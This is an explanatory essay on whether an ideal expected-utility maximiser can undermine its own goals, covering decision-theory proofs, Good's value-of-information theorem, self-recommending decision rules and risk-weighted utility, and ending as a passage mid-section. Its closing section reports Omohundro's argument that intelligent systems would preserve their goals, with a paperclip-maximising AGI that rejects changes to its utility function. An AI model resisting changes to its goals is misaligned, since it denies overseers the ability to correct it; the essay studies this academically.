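# Can an ideal expected-utility maximiser undermine its own goals?

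## What does it mean to maximise expected utility?

Expected utility theory is the best-known account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent following the theory assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes an option with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli published a version of the idea in 1738, and economists, statisticians and philosophers have worked on it since. Economists often use it to predict what people do, with mixed success. Philosophers mostly treat it as a standard for what people should do, which is the use that matters for whether a maximiser can undermine its own goals.

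Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, describes a decision theory as an account of means-ends reasoning that is agnostic about whether someone's ends are good or bad. So an agent that perfectly maximises expected utility always takes the option that is best by its own reckoning, whatever it wants. Such an agent can still end up with an outcome it ranks near the bottom. An investor can make the right bet and lose the money, or a patient can pick the better medicine and get sicker. How this can happen depends largely on what "worse" means, which takes a few definitions to make precise.

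### The parts of a decision

An *outcome* is one way things may turn out, complete in every respect the agent cares about. A textbook chapter, *Modelling Rational Agents*, illustrates this with a prisoner who must confess or stay silent while a partner faces the same choice. If both confess, each gets five years; if both stay silent, each gets one; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight. A prisoner who cares only about their own sentence does better by confessing, whatever the partner does. A prisoner who wants the smallest combined sentence does better by staying silent, whatever the partner does. For this second prisoner, "I go free" is no longer an outcome, because it leaves out the partner's eight years, which the prisoner also cares about.

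A *lottery* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Every option gives the agent one. A perfectly safe option is just a lottery with a single outcome at probability 1. The probabilities are usually the agent's own *credences*, where a credence is the probability an agent assigns to a claim. A *utility function* is an assignment of numbers to outcomes that records how strongly the agent prefers each. *Expected utility* is then the average of the utilities of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the world may be in any of the states $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and $u(A, s_i)$ is the utility of taking option $A$ when the state is $s_i$, then

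$$EU(A) = P(s_1)\,u(A,s_1) + \dots + P(s_n)\,u(A,s_n).$$

An *ideal maximiser* computes this sum without making errors or using any resources, and always takes an option with the highest sum. If several options tie for the highest, it may take any of them.

Pettigrew illustrates this with a medical example. A doctor is sure that a patient has one of two illnesses but cannot tell which. Medicine 1 almost completely cures illness 1 and has no effect on illness 2. Medicine 2 completely cures illness 2 and makes a patient with illness 1 worse. After listening to the doctor, the patient has credence 0.4 in illness 1 and 0.6 in illness 2. Her present condition has utility 3.

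| | Illness 1 (credence 0.4) | Illness 2 (credence 0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

The sum for medicine 1 is (0.4 × 9) + (0.6 × 3) = 5.4. The sum for medicine 2 is (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 10) = 6. An ideal maximiser in the patient's place therefore takes medicine 2.

Medicine 2's advantage isn't overwhelming. The medicines would tie if her credence in illness 1 were 0.4375, and medicine 1 would have the higher expected utility if her credence were above that. Medicine 2 also carries a 40% chance of leaving her at 0, which is worse than her current state, while medicine 1 could not make her worse off.

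The calculation also assumes that her choice neither affects which illness she has nor gives her any evidence about it. This assumption holds for medicines, but it can fail when someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. Decision theorists disagree about how to compute expected utility in such cases.

### Where the numbers come from

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick would have taken a near-cure's utility of 9 as an amount of pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now take it as a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, and the preferences need not be selfish. Someone who would rather die than let their child die assigns a higher utility to their own death than to the child's. So an outcome can be terrible for an agent's health, wealth or survival and still have high utility for that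 agent. To tell whether a ruined maximiser defeated its own goals, we first have to know what those goals were.

A person's preferences between gambles can be used to assign numerical utilities to outcomes, as well as to rank them. Frank Ramsey worked out how to do this in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the method in 1944. In the patient's table, the scale is set by fixing the two extremes, with getting worse at 0 and a complete cure at 10. The 9 for a near-cure then means that she is indifferent between a near-cure for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of a complete cure and a 10% chance of getting worse. The 3 for her present condition means that she is indifferent between staying as she is and a gamble with a 30% chance of a complete cure and a 70% chance of getting worse.

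The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, a comparison that the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* develops at length. Multiplying every utility in the table by 10 and adding 7 changes the expected utilities to 61 and 67, which leaves medicine 2 ahead. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities do matter. If the patient minded her present condition less, so that its utility was 5 instead of 3, her ranking of the four outcomes would stay the same, but medicine 1 would have an expected utility of 6.6 and she should take it.

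This way of measuring utility uses the expected-utility rule to infer utilities from choices, and it works only if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). If it ranks a lottery between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as that lottery (continuity). And if it likes B at least as much as A, that stays true after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery (independence). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, and that this function is unique apart from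 its zero and unit. The theorem doesn't show that the agent does any arithmetic, and it gives no reason to want one thing over another. It also leaves open whether a rational agent must satisfy the conditions.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with given probabilities, but the patient's 0.4 is her own opinion. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers cases like hers. It starts from preferences over acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. If those preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they fix both a utility function and a single set of credences, relative to which the agent maximises expected utility. Preferences can fix credences because bets reveal what people believe. Someone who would rather bet on illness 2 than on illness 1 for the same prize thinks illness 2 more likely. The theorem requires a very large stock of acts, some of them absurd, such as one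 that brings total bliss in every state, including those in which a meteor has wiped out humanity. On Savage's approach, "expected" in "expected utility" can mean expected according to the agent's own credences, even if they are badly wrong about the world.

### Money, lives and risk

Maximising expected utility is the same as maximising expected money, or expected lives saved, only if the agent's utility function is linear in money or lives. Bernoulli's example was a ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, which pays 10,000 on average. He thought that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it but a pauper could not, because losing 9,000 ducats would reduce the pauper's utility far more than the rich man's.

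The same textbook's chapter *Risk* gives a numerical version. An agent can take £100 for certain, or a gamble with a 20% chance of £1,000 and otherwise nothing, which pays £200 on average. If the agent's utilities for £0, £100 and £1,000 are 0, 1 and 4, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 and the certain £100 has a utility of 1. An ideal maximiser therefore takes the £100, even though the gamble pays more on average. The same formal reasoning applies to a choice between saving one person for certain and a 1% chance of saving a thousand. An agent that counts every life equally takes the gamble, which saves ten people on average. An agent that assigns utility 1 to saving one person and 50 to saving a thousand takes the certain rescue, because the gamble's expected utility is only 0.5. One may well think the second agent's values are poor, but it is still maximising expected utility.

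Curved utility does not account for every kind of caution, though. Maurice Allais found a pattern of choices that no utility function over money can fit. In the version in *Risk*, an urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. People choose first between £1,000 if the ball is green or blue and £1,200 if it is green. They then choose between £1,000 whatever happens and a gamble that pays £1,000 on red, £1,200 on green and nothing on blue. Many prefer the £1,200 bet in the first choice and the certain £1,000 in the second. Write out the expected utilities and cancel what the options share on red. The first preference requires

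$$0.19\,u(1200) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.20\,u(1000),$$

and the second requires exactly the reverse.

Some theorists conclude that these people are irrational. Others reply that the outcomes were not fully described, because getting nothing after turning down a certain £1,000 may be a different outcome, to the person choosing, from getting nothing when that was likely anyway. The second reply seems right, within limits, since outcomes are supposed to include everything the agent cares about. But if theorists may add any feature of a choice to the outcomes after seeing the choice, almost any behaviour will count as maximising something, and the claim that maximisers never undermine themselves will be trivial. The claim is substantive only if the outcomes and utilities are settled before anyone looks at what the agent chose.

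### Four things "worse off" can mean

Someone who says that an ideal maximiser made itself worse off may mean only that the result was bad. For example, the patient takes medicine 2, turns out to have illness 1, and ends up with 0, the lowest number in her table. The choice turned out badly *ex post*, after she knows the outcome, but it was still the better choice *ex ante*, before she knew it, because medicine 2 had the higher expected utility even after she accounted for the 40% chance of illness 1.

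The complaint may also come from somebody with different credences or utilities. The patient's brother dreads any deterioration and would put −20 where she put 0, which gives medicine 2 an expected utility of −2. Another doctor agrees with her utilities but is 70% sure that she has illness 1, which gives medicine 1 an expected utility of 7.2 and medicine 2 an expected utility of 3. Both think she chose badly. The doctor may be right about the illness, in which case she has good reason to listen before she decides. But neither has shown that her choice was bad given the credences and utilities she had when she made it.

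A third critic says she would have done better with another decision rule. Maximin, for example, picks the option whose worst case is best, which here is medicine 1, with a worst case of 3. If she has illness 1, maximin gets her 9 and maximising expected utility gets her 0, but if she has illness 2, maximin gets her 3 and maximising gets her 10. As Pettigrew argues, poor performance in one situation is not usually a reason to discard a tool that may do well in others. A better test is which rule an agent should expect to serve it best over all the decisions it might face. Pettigrew calls a decision theory "self-undermining" when it fails to recommend itself on that test, so his term applies to rules, not single choices. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, conclude that Savage's form of expected utility theory always passes. But Savage's form assumes that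 acts don't bear on states, so the result doesn't settle what happens when others predict the agent's choice.

The remaining complaint is that a maximiser chose an option although another available one had higher expected utility by its own credences and utility function at that time. This is *self-undermining in expectation*. It would be a failure by the maximiser's own standards, and none of the other three complaints amounts to it. *The guarantee* is the claim that an ideal maximiser is never self-undermining in expectation, and its proof needs little beyond the definitions above. The patient would be self-undermining in expectation if she took medicine 1, which has an expected utility of 5.4, when she could have chosen an option with an expected utility of 6. This would be true even if she turned out to have illness 1 and the medicine almost cured her.

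## Why can an ideal maximiser never prefer a worse lottery?

Suppose an ideal maximiser takes option $A$. By definition, no option available to it has a higher expected utility than $A$, so every available option $B$ satisfies

$$EU(B) \le EU(A).$$

An ideal maximiser chooses $A$ only if every available $B$ has $EU(B) \le EU(A)$. To undermine itself in expectation, it would have to choose $A$ over some available $B$ with $EU(B) > EU(A)$, which is impossible. By the agent's own standard, a worse lottery is one with lower expected utility, so the agent never takes a worse lottery when a better one is available.

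The proof uses only the fact that the chosen option has the highest expected utility. It therefore holds whatever the agent wants, however accurate its credences are, and whether the options are medicines, plans or decision rules. It also holds whether the agent stores credences and utilities and calculates with them or only acts as if it did. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) distinguishes these as two things people may mean when they predict that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility.

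For a single choice, the guarantee is trivial. On Pettigrew's statement of the theory, an option is impermissible exactly when some alternative has higher expected utility, so an agent that always follows this rule never chooses a worse option. But the agents that worry us mostly get into trouble over time, when they abandon a plan or choose worse because of something they learned. The rule doesn't prevent a series of choices, each best when the agent makes it, from adding up to a course of action the agent ranked low at the start. Ruling that out takes some probability theory, so the guarantee for a series of choices is more than a restatement of the rule.

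### Plans

One way to handle plans is to treat a whole policy as a single option. The essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* describes a perfect reasoner that works out what it would do in every conceivable situation and writes the answers in a lookup table. Its only choice is which table to use, and the one-step proof applies to tables just as it does to medicines. But the agent still has to act on the table later, when it knows more, and the guarantee would be worth much less if the agent then preferred to abandon the table.

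It won't prefer this if it keeps the same utility function and updates its credences by Bayes' rule. On learning that $A$ is true, an agent following Bayes' rule replaces its credence in each state $s$ with

$$P(s \mid A) = \frac{P(s \text{ and } A)}{P(A)}.$$

The proof uses backward induction, starting with the last choice the agent could face on each possible course of events and working back to the first. No other choice comes after the last one, so the one-step proof applies. If another choice comes just before it, the agent is choosing between groups of final options. The best option overall is the best of the groups' best members, so picking the group with the best member, and then that member, gives the same result as picking from the full list at the outset.

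The other possibility is that a chance event comes just before the last choice. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the options the agent will have if $A$ happens, and let $Z$ be whatever it gets if $A$ doesn't happen. The plan "take $X_i$ if $A$ happens" has an expected utility of

$$P(A)\,EU(X_i \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,EU(Z \mid \text{not } A).$$

The second term is the same for every $X_i$, and $P(A)$ only scales the first. So if $P(A)$ is above zero, the best plan uses the $X_i$ with the highest $EU(X_i \mid A)$, which is what the agent will maximise if $A$ happens. Repeating these steps back to the start extends the result to any decision with finitely many stages. The policy that is best in advance is still best at every later point the agent thought it had some chance of reaching.

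Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees*, prove the result from these two cases and give a small example. An event $A$ has probability 0.5. If it happens, the agent chooses between a certain utility of 1 and a gamble with a 60% chance of 2 and otherwise 0. If it doesn't happen, the agent gets a different gamble worth 1.2. In advance, planning to gamble has an expected utility of 1.2, and planning to take the certain 1 has an expected utility of 1.1. Once $A$ has happened, the gamble is worth 1.2 and the certain option is worth 1. The gap doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 because $A$ is no longer only 50% likely, but the agent still prefers the gamble.

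If $A$ has probability 0, both plans are worth 1.2 in advance, and a maximiser may adopt either. Suppose it adopts the plan to take the certain 1 and $A$ happens anyway. It then thinks its plan is worse than gambling. The result therefore has to exclude points that the agent was sure it would never reach.

Other rules for choosing don't provide this protection. In another of Huntley and Troffaes's examples, a cautious agent has a range of credences instead of one set, and judges each plan by its lowest expected utility across the range. The agent may later have the chance to make a bet that wins 2 or loses 1. In advance, a plan to bet scores 0.5 and a plan to refuse scores −0.2, so the agent plans to bet. When the time comes, betting scores −0.4 and refusing scores 0, so it refuses. It follows its rule both times but carries out the plan it had ranked lower.

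*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), which proposes an alternative to maximising expected utility, cites a result by Epstein and Le Breton that any such alternative leads to inconsistent plans, given certain minimal assumptions. An agent can limit the damage by predicting its own changes of mind and choosing only among plans that it will carry out, but this rules out some plans that it ranks highly.

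Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, asks which preferences allow an agent to avoid mistakes it could have foreseen, as opposed to bad luck. In an example he borrows from Savage, a man buying a car for \$2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio for \$2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling next to the price of the car. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay \$93.85 for a radio. Hammond proves that an agent's preferences allow it to avoid such mistakes in every finite decision tree if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of Savage's sure-thing principle. According to the sure-thing principle, when two acts differ only if some event happens, the agent should rank them as it would if it knew that the event had happened. With continuity and some further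 technical conditions, these preferences are those of an expected-utility maximiser that gives no possible event a probability of zero.

So maximisers avoid predictable mistakes, and on Hammond's assumptions only maximisers do so in every possible decision tree. This is a strong argument for expected-utility theory, but it requires the agent to choose at each point by looking only at the consequences still open to it. Anyone who thinks past risks or forgone options can matter to what one should do now will not accept that requirement.

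### Learning

Backward induction shows that new information won't make a maximiser want to abandon its policy, but it doesn't show whether the agent might do better by avoiding the information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that a maximiser never expects to do better by avoiding free information. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces the idea back further, to a form of the theorem in Savage's 1954 book and to two manuscript pages that Ramsey wrote in the 1920s and never published.

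Suppose that the agent can observe one of several results before it chooses, and write $e$ for a result. By the rules of probability, an option's expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after each result, weighted by the chance of that result:

$$EU(a) = \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a \mid e).$$

An agent that chooses now has to take the same option whatever the result would have been, so the best it can get is the left-hand side below. An agent that looks first can take the best option for each result, which is worth the right-hand side:

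$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a \mid e) \;\le\; \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e).$$

The inequality holds because an agent that looks first can still take the option that would be best if it chose now, whatever the result, and it will switch only when another option is better given that result. So every term on the right is at least as large as the matching term on the left. The right-hand side is strictly larger if the agent assigns positive probability to a result that would make it switch.

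In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow draw an analogy with taxes. A government whose only goal is to maximise total after-tax income can impose one tax regime on the whole United States or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state can't give a lower total, because the government could always choose the same regime everywhere.

The medicine example shows how much information can be worth. The patient has credence 0.4 in illness 1 and 0.6 in illness 2, and without further information she takes medicine 2, which has an expected utility of 6. Suppose her doctor offers a free test that is right 80% of the time whichever illness she has. The probability that the test indicates illness 1 is (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.44. By Bayes' rule, that result would raise her credence in illness 1 to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73. The probability that it indicates illness 2 is 0.56, and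 that result would lower her credence in illness 1 to 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14.

| | Result "illness 1" (chance 0.44) | Result "illness 2" (chance 0.56) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in illness 1 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Expected utility of medicine 1 | 7.36 | 3.86 | 5.4 |
| Expected utility of medicine 2 | 2.73 | 8.57 | 6 |
| Expected utility of the better medicine | 7.36 | 8.57 | 8.04 |

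If she takes the test and follows the result, her expected utility rises from 6 to 8.04. So she should take the test even if it is uncomfortable, as long as the discomfort lowers her utility by less than 2.04.

The test could still harm her. There's a 12% chance that she has illness 2 and gets the wrong result, in which case she takes medicine 1 and ends up at 3. Without the test, she would have been completely cured, at 10. But there's a 32% chance that she has illness 1 and gets the right result, which takes her from 0 to 9. The expected gain of 0.32 × 9 = 2.88 exceeds the expected loss of 0.12 × 7 = 0.84 by 2.04. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about a racing tip, which may mislead even though, by Good's theorem, listening to it is better in expectation.

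A much less accurate test, right only 52% of the time, would not help her. A result of "illness 1" would raise her credence in illness 1 to about 0.42, but medicine 1 is the better choice only if that credence is above 0.4375. She would therefore take medicine 2 whatever the result, and her expected utility would stay at 6.

### Can an agent expect to think less of its choice?

The medicine 2 row of the table also answers a different worry. Suppose the patient settles on medicine 2 and will see the test result afterwards. She knows that the result may change how good her choice looks. With probability 0.44 she will value medicine 2 at 2.73, and with probability 0.56 she will value it at 8.57. The average is

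$$(0.44 \times 2.73) + (0.56 \times 8.57) \approx 6,$$

which is what she thinks it is worth now. This is no accident of the numbers. It follows from the averaging equation above, which holds for any option and any set of possible results.

So she can't expect, on average, to come to think less of medicine 2. If she did, she would already think less of it. *Why you must maximize expected utility* makes the same point about evidence in general, that new information can make a hypothesis more likely, but not predictably. Her expected advantage from medicine 2 over medicine 1 also stays at 0.6.

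The claim is only about averages, so she still has a 44% chance of coming to think that medicine 2 was the worse choice. With other numbers, an agent could think its valuation will very likely fall a little, as long as a small chance of a large rise makes up for it. She can also expect whichever medicine looks better after the test to have an average value of 8.04, which is higher than her current valuation of medicine 2. This gives her a reason to take the test before choosing, but not to choose medicine 1 now.

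### When does an agent trust what it will learn?

Good's proof covers an agent that learns some fact for certain, and people rarely learn that way. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to observations that only make a proposition more or less probable, such as a glimpse of a cloth in poor light. Skyrms drops any assumption about what causes the change in belief. He requires only that the agent trust the change, meaning that if it supposes its later credence in some claim will be $x$, its present credence in that claim, given that supposition, should also be $x$. If this holds, the expected value of choosing after the change is at least as high as that of choosing now.

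Ulysses doesn't meet this condition. He believes that the sirens' song will convince him that the rocks are safe, but he now thinks they will be just as dangerous then. So he has his crew plug their ears and tie him to the mast, and he is right to keep himself from acting on his later beliefs. He would be wrong to do this if those beliefs were going to come from a chart of the rocks instead.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) includes a general version of Good's result and restates it for AI alignment as the claim that a Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself. This seems right as long as the later version has only learned more, but it doesn't cover a later version with different goals.

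Not everyone accepts the theorem, even for free information. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. Ahmed and Salow give an example that shows how much can depend on these presuppositions. An unmarked clock has a single hand that points in one of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. An observer can tell where it points only to within one position either way. A bet on "odd" and a bet on "even" each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar. Before looking, the observer gives each a 50% chance of winning and buys neither. Suppose the hand is at 52. A glance narrows the possibilities to 51, 52 and 53, two of which are odd, so the observer's credence in "odd" rises to two thirds and the bet on "odd" looks worth buying. But 52 is even, so the bet loses. At every position, a glance favours the losing bet in this way, so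 an observer who looks always loses 60 cents.

The observer can work this out beforehand, so it will refuse to look. It never takes an option that it ranks below another at the time, so the guarantee still holds. Good's theorem doesn't apply because its proof requires the possible observations to be mutually exclusive, and "between 51 and 53" is compatible with "between 52 and 54". Skyrms's condition fails too. The observer knows before looking that it will end up split evenly between 51, 52 and 53 only if the hand is at 52. Its present credence in 52, conditional on ending up in that state, is therefore 1, but its credence in 52 once it is in that state will be only a third.

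An obvious objection is that an observer who knew what it had learned would deduce that the hand was at 52, because only that position produces that evidence. Ahmed and Salow reply that an observer can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is, and can act rationally on a belief without knowing that it has that belief. They also concede that the problem goes away if a glance leaves the observer confident enough of the middle position. Their reply is plausible for people and animals, but less so for an ideal maximiser that calculates with its own credences, since such an agent presumably knows what they are.

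Their other counterexample is an agent with the Allais preferences, which doesn't maximise expected utility at all. Suppose a ball is drawn from the urn with 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. If the agent learns that the ball isn't red, both of its choices become a choice between £1,000 for certain and a 95% chance of £1,200. Whichever it then prefers, it will have reversed one of its original preferences. If it learns that the ball is red, its options within each choice pay the same, so the information doesn't help it. In one of the two choices, it therefore has a reason to refuse free information, and might even pay to avoid it. Ahmed and Salow use the example to show that Good's theorem is only as secure as the independence condition, which rules these preferences out. They don't claim that the preferences are rational.

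### The conditions

The results about single choices, plans and learning are theorems. So if a maximiser seems to have defeated its own goals, either at least one of the theorems' conditions below fails, or the complaint is about something other than expected utility at the time of the choice.

1. The agent has one utility function. If its preferences change after it makes a plan, its later choices maximise a different sum, and the plan may no longer come top.
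2. It has one set of credences, which it updates by Bayes' rule on evidence that it can identify. Ulysses expects to break this condition, and so does the observer of the clock.
3. The comparison is between the same options at the same time. A patient who takes medicine 2 before anyone has invented the test hasn't passed over the option of taking the test. Observing must also leave the options as they were. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and makes sure that it is dry by lighting it.
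4. Calculation is exact and free. If the patient miscalculated the value of medicine 1 as 6.4 instead of 5.4, she would take it and be self-undermining in expectation, because what counts is the correct sum.
5. The states don't depend on the agent's choice or on anyone's prediction of it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this independence among the requirements of Good's theorem and notes that the theorem breaks down in games where it fails, so that more information can lower expected utility.
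6. A best option exists. With a finite number of options there always is one, but an agent choosing from an endless list of ever better options has no maximum to take.

The one-step proof doesn't need everything on this list. For example, it doesn't require states to be independent of choices. Whichever way of calculating expected utility is right when they are not independent, an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility has not rejected a better one by that measure. Without independence, it is unclear which formula the agent should use, and whether it will still want to keep to its plans and accept free information.

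## Would an ideal maximiser change its own decision rule or goal?

The agents so far have chosen among medicines, bets and plans, with fixed decision rules and utility functions. But an agent may also be able to choose its decision rule or utility function. A patient about to go under anaesthetic can appoint someone to decide for her, and that person may use a different rule. A program with access to its own source code could rewrite the part that specifies its goal. If a maximiser would use such an opportunity to stop maximising or to adopt a different goal, the guarantee would protect its original goals only until the opportunity arose.

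### Choosing a decision rule

Pettigrew's test treats decision rules as options. The agent must choose a rule now, before it knows which decision it will face, though it has a probability for each possibility. A rule's utility in a given situation is the utility of the option the agent would choose there by following the rule. A decision theory is *self-recommending* if, when it is used to choose among decision theories, it is one of the permissible choices.

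To see why expected utility theory passes, write $P(D)$ for the probability of facing decision $D$, and $EU(r, D)$ for the expected utility of the option that rule $r$ picks in $D$. The expected utility of adopting $r$ is then

$$\sum_D P(D)\,EU(r, D).$$

In every $D$, the expected-utility rule picks an option with the highest $EU$. No other rule can have a larger term in the sum, so none can have a larger total. Pettigrew's Theorem 1 is the same argument with an integral instead of a sum and a clause for ties. The result holds whichever decisions the agent thinks are likely.

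Suppose the patient from the earlier example can appoint a proxy to choose for her, and the proxy will face one of two choices with equal probability. One is the choice between medicines 1 and 2, which have expected utilities of 5.4 and 6. The other is between medicine 3, which has utility 5 whichever illness she has, and medicine 4, which has utility 10 if she has illness 1 and 4 if she has illness 2. Given her credences of 0.4 in illness 1 and 0.6 in illness 2, medicine 4 has an expected utility of 6.4. A proxy who maximises expected utility with her credences would choose medicines 2 and 4, which average 6.2 by her estimates. A proxy who uses maximin would choose medicines 1 and 3, which average 5.2. A proxy who maximises expected utility but is 70% sure of illness 1 would choose medicines 1 and 4, which average 5.9. So she would rather appoint someone who shares both her rule and her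 credences, unless she thinks the other person knows something she doesn't.

Pettigrew and colleagues add a converse. If a rule has any positive probability of picking an option that doesn't maximise expected utility, adopting it has strictly lower expected utility than adopting the expected-utility rule. They also drop the assumption that the agent learns nothing about the world from finding out which decision it faces. The result still holds as long as the agent updates its credences on that information before choosing. All of this assumes, as Savage did, that states are independent of choices.

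Passing the test is weak evidence for a theory. Pettigrew points out that a theory on which every option is permissible also passes, and it is plainly wrong. *Choosing from a point of view*, a lecture handout (Pettigrew 2025), also lists maximin among the theories that sometimes pass. The test is more useful for ruling theories out, and its main target is a rival to expected utility theory that many philosophers take seriously.

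### Would a more cautious agent keep its rule?

The rival is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory. According to Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, an agent's preferences depend on its utilities, its credences and a third attitude, which is how much weight it gives to what happens in an option's worse states. A *risk function* $r$ represents this attitude. It turns each probability into a weight, with $r(0) = 0$ and $r(1) = 1$. If an option's possible utilities, from worst to best, are $u_1, \dots, u_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its risk-weighted expected utility is

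$$u_1 + r(p_2 + \dots + p_n)(u_2 - u_1) + \dots + r(p_n)(u_n - u_{n-1}).$$

The agent starts from the worst case and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability $p$ of doing at least that well. If $r(p) = p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, improvements on the worst case count for less, and the agent is risk-averse. With the same credences and utilities as before, the patient then values medicine 1 at 3 + (0.4² × 6) = 3.96 and medicine 2 at 0 + (0.6² × 10) = 3.6, so she takes medicine 1.

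Buchak's theory permits the Allais preferences. Pettigrew and colleagues show that any theory that permits them fails the test in some situations. Suppose that an agent with $r(p) = p^2$ assigns utility 0 to getting nothing, 1 to £1m and 2 to £5m. It may face a choice between a certain £1m and shares that pay £5m if a company survives and nothing if it goes bust. The agent thinks the chance of bankruptcy is 1 in 11. If it faces this choice, it values the shares at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and prefers them to the certain £1m.

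Now suppose the agent has to leave instructions with its broker in advance. It thinks there is an 11% chance that the broker will face this choice, and an 89% chance that there will be no choice and the agent will receive £1m. If it tells the broker to buy the shares, it has a 1% chance of nothing, an 89% chance of £1m and a 10% chance of £5m, which it values at 0.99² + 0.1², or about 0.99. If it tells the broker to take the certain £1m, it gets £1m whatever happens, which it values at 1. So it tells the broker to turn down the shares, although it would buy them if it faced the choice itself.

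An agent with Allais preferences that would take the certain £1m has the opposite problem. If it gets nothing when the choice doesn't come up, it will want its broker to buy the shares. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities wants the shares at every stage. Pettigrew and colleagues show that any strict violation of the independence condition produces a conflict like this.

There are two arguments for counting this against a theory. One is that the correct theory of rational choice couldn't forbid agents from following it. The other is that the agent gets conflicting advice about the same choice, with nothing to explain the conflict. Unlike Ulysses, the agent with the broker doesn't expect anything to corrupt its beliefs or change its tastes, and will only find out which choice it has.

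The broker set-up is rather contrived, but the conflict can also arise when an agent is unsure about its future choices in more ordinary ways. In a 2023 draft, Pettigrew considers an agent that has credence 0.3 in one of two states and will choose between two options. Each of the four utilities is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent's risk function is $p^2$, it would rather use any of the less risk-averse functions $p^m$ with $m$ between about 1.2 and 2. It doesn't prefer plain expected utility, where $m = 1$, to its own rule, although a risk-seeking agent with the function $p^{0.5}$ does.

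The $p^2$ agent sometimes prefers to become slightly more risk-averse. When its only decision is whether to buy a single bet, and some prices are likelier than others, it can prefer $p^{2.1}$. So risk-averse agents would not necessarily become ordinary maximisers on reflection. They would often prefer a different rule, but which one depends on the decisions they expect.

The published paper extends these calculations to credences from 0.1 to 0.9, exponents from 0.5 to 2 (other than 1) and 25 different probability distributions over the utilities. In every case, the agent strictly prefers some other way of choosing. But Pettigrew and colleagues don't have a general theorem, and they acknowledge that a defender of the theory could deny being uncertain in any of these ways.

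A defender can also cite Pettigrew's lecture, which describes an agent with $r(p) = p^3$ that keeps its rule even though the rule sometimes makes it give up a sure profit. The agent thinks a tennis player is 50% likely to win her match. It may be offered two bets, one on her winning and one on her losing, each of which gains 2 or loses 1. Taking both would guarantee a profit of 1, but the agent considers them one at a time and declines both. However, it thinks it is just as likely to be offered two such bets on her winning, and taking those could lose 2. When it compares policies without knowing which pair it will be offered, it prefers to decline every bet, because by its own standards avoiding the possible loss is worth giving up the sure profit.

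The defender's other main reply is *resolute choice*. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes a resolute agent as one that chooses the strategy that looks best at the start and never revises it. If such an agent had planned to turn down the shares, it would turn them down. In reply to earlier objections by Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, Buchak defends the agent with $r(p) = p^2$ as rational over time. She thinks it can be either resolute or "sophisticated", meaning that it predicts its own later choices and plans around them.

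Resolute choice removes the conflict in the agent's actions. But when the resolute agent turns down the shares, it takes an option worth 1 over one it now values at 1.65. Whether that is a fault depends on whether past plans can give an agent reasons to act, and Buchak's side can reasonably say they can. An ordinary maximiser doesn't need to settle this question, because it still prefers the option it planned to take.

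### Three ways to evaluate a change of goal

A similar argument seems to show that a maximiser would keep its utility function. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions pursue that goal too. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that wants only paperclips. If it considers wanting thumbtacks instead, it still wants paperclips while it decides, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Its current goal would very likely lead to more.

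This argument assumes that the AGI judges the change by its present goal and foresees how it would behave afterwards. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the conclusion depends on these two assumptions. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

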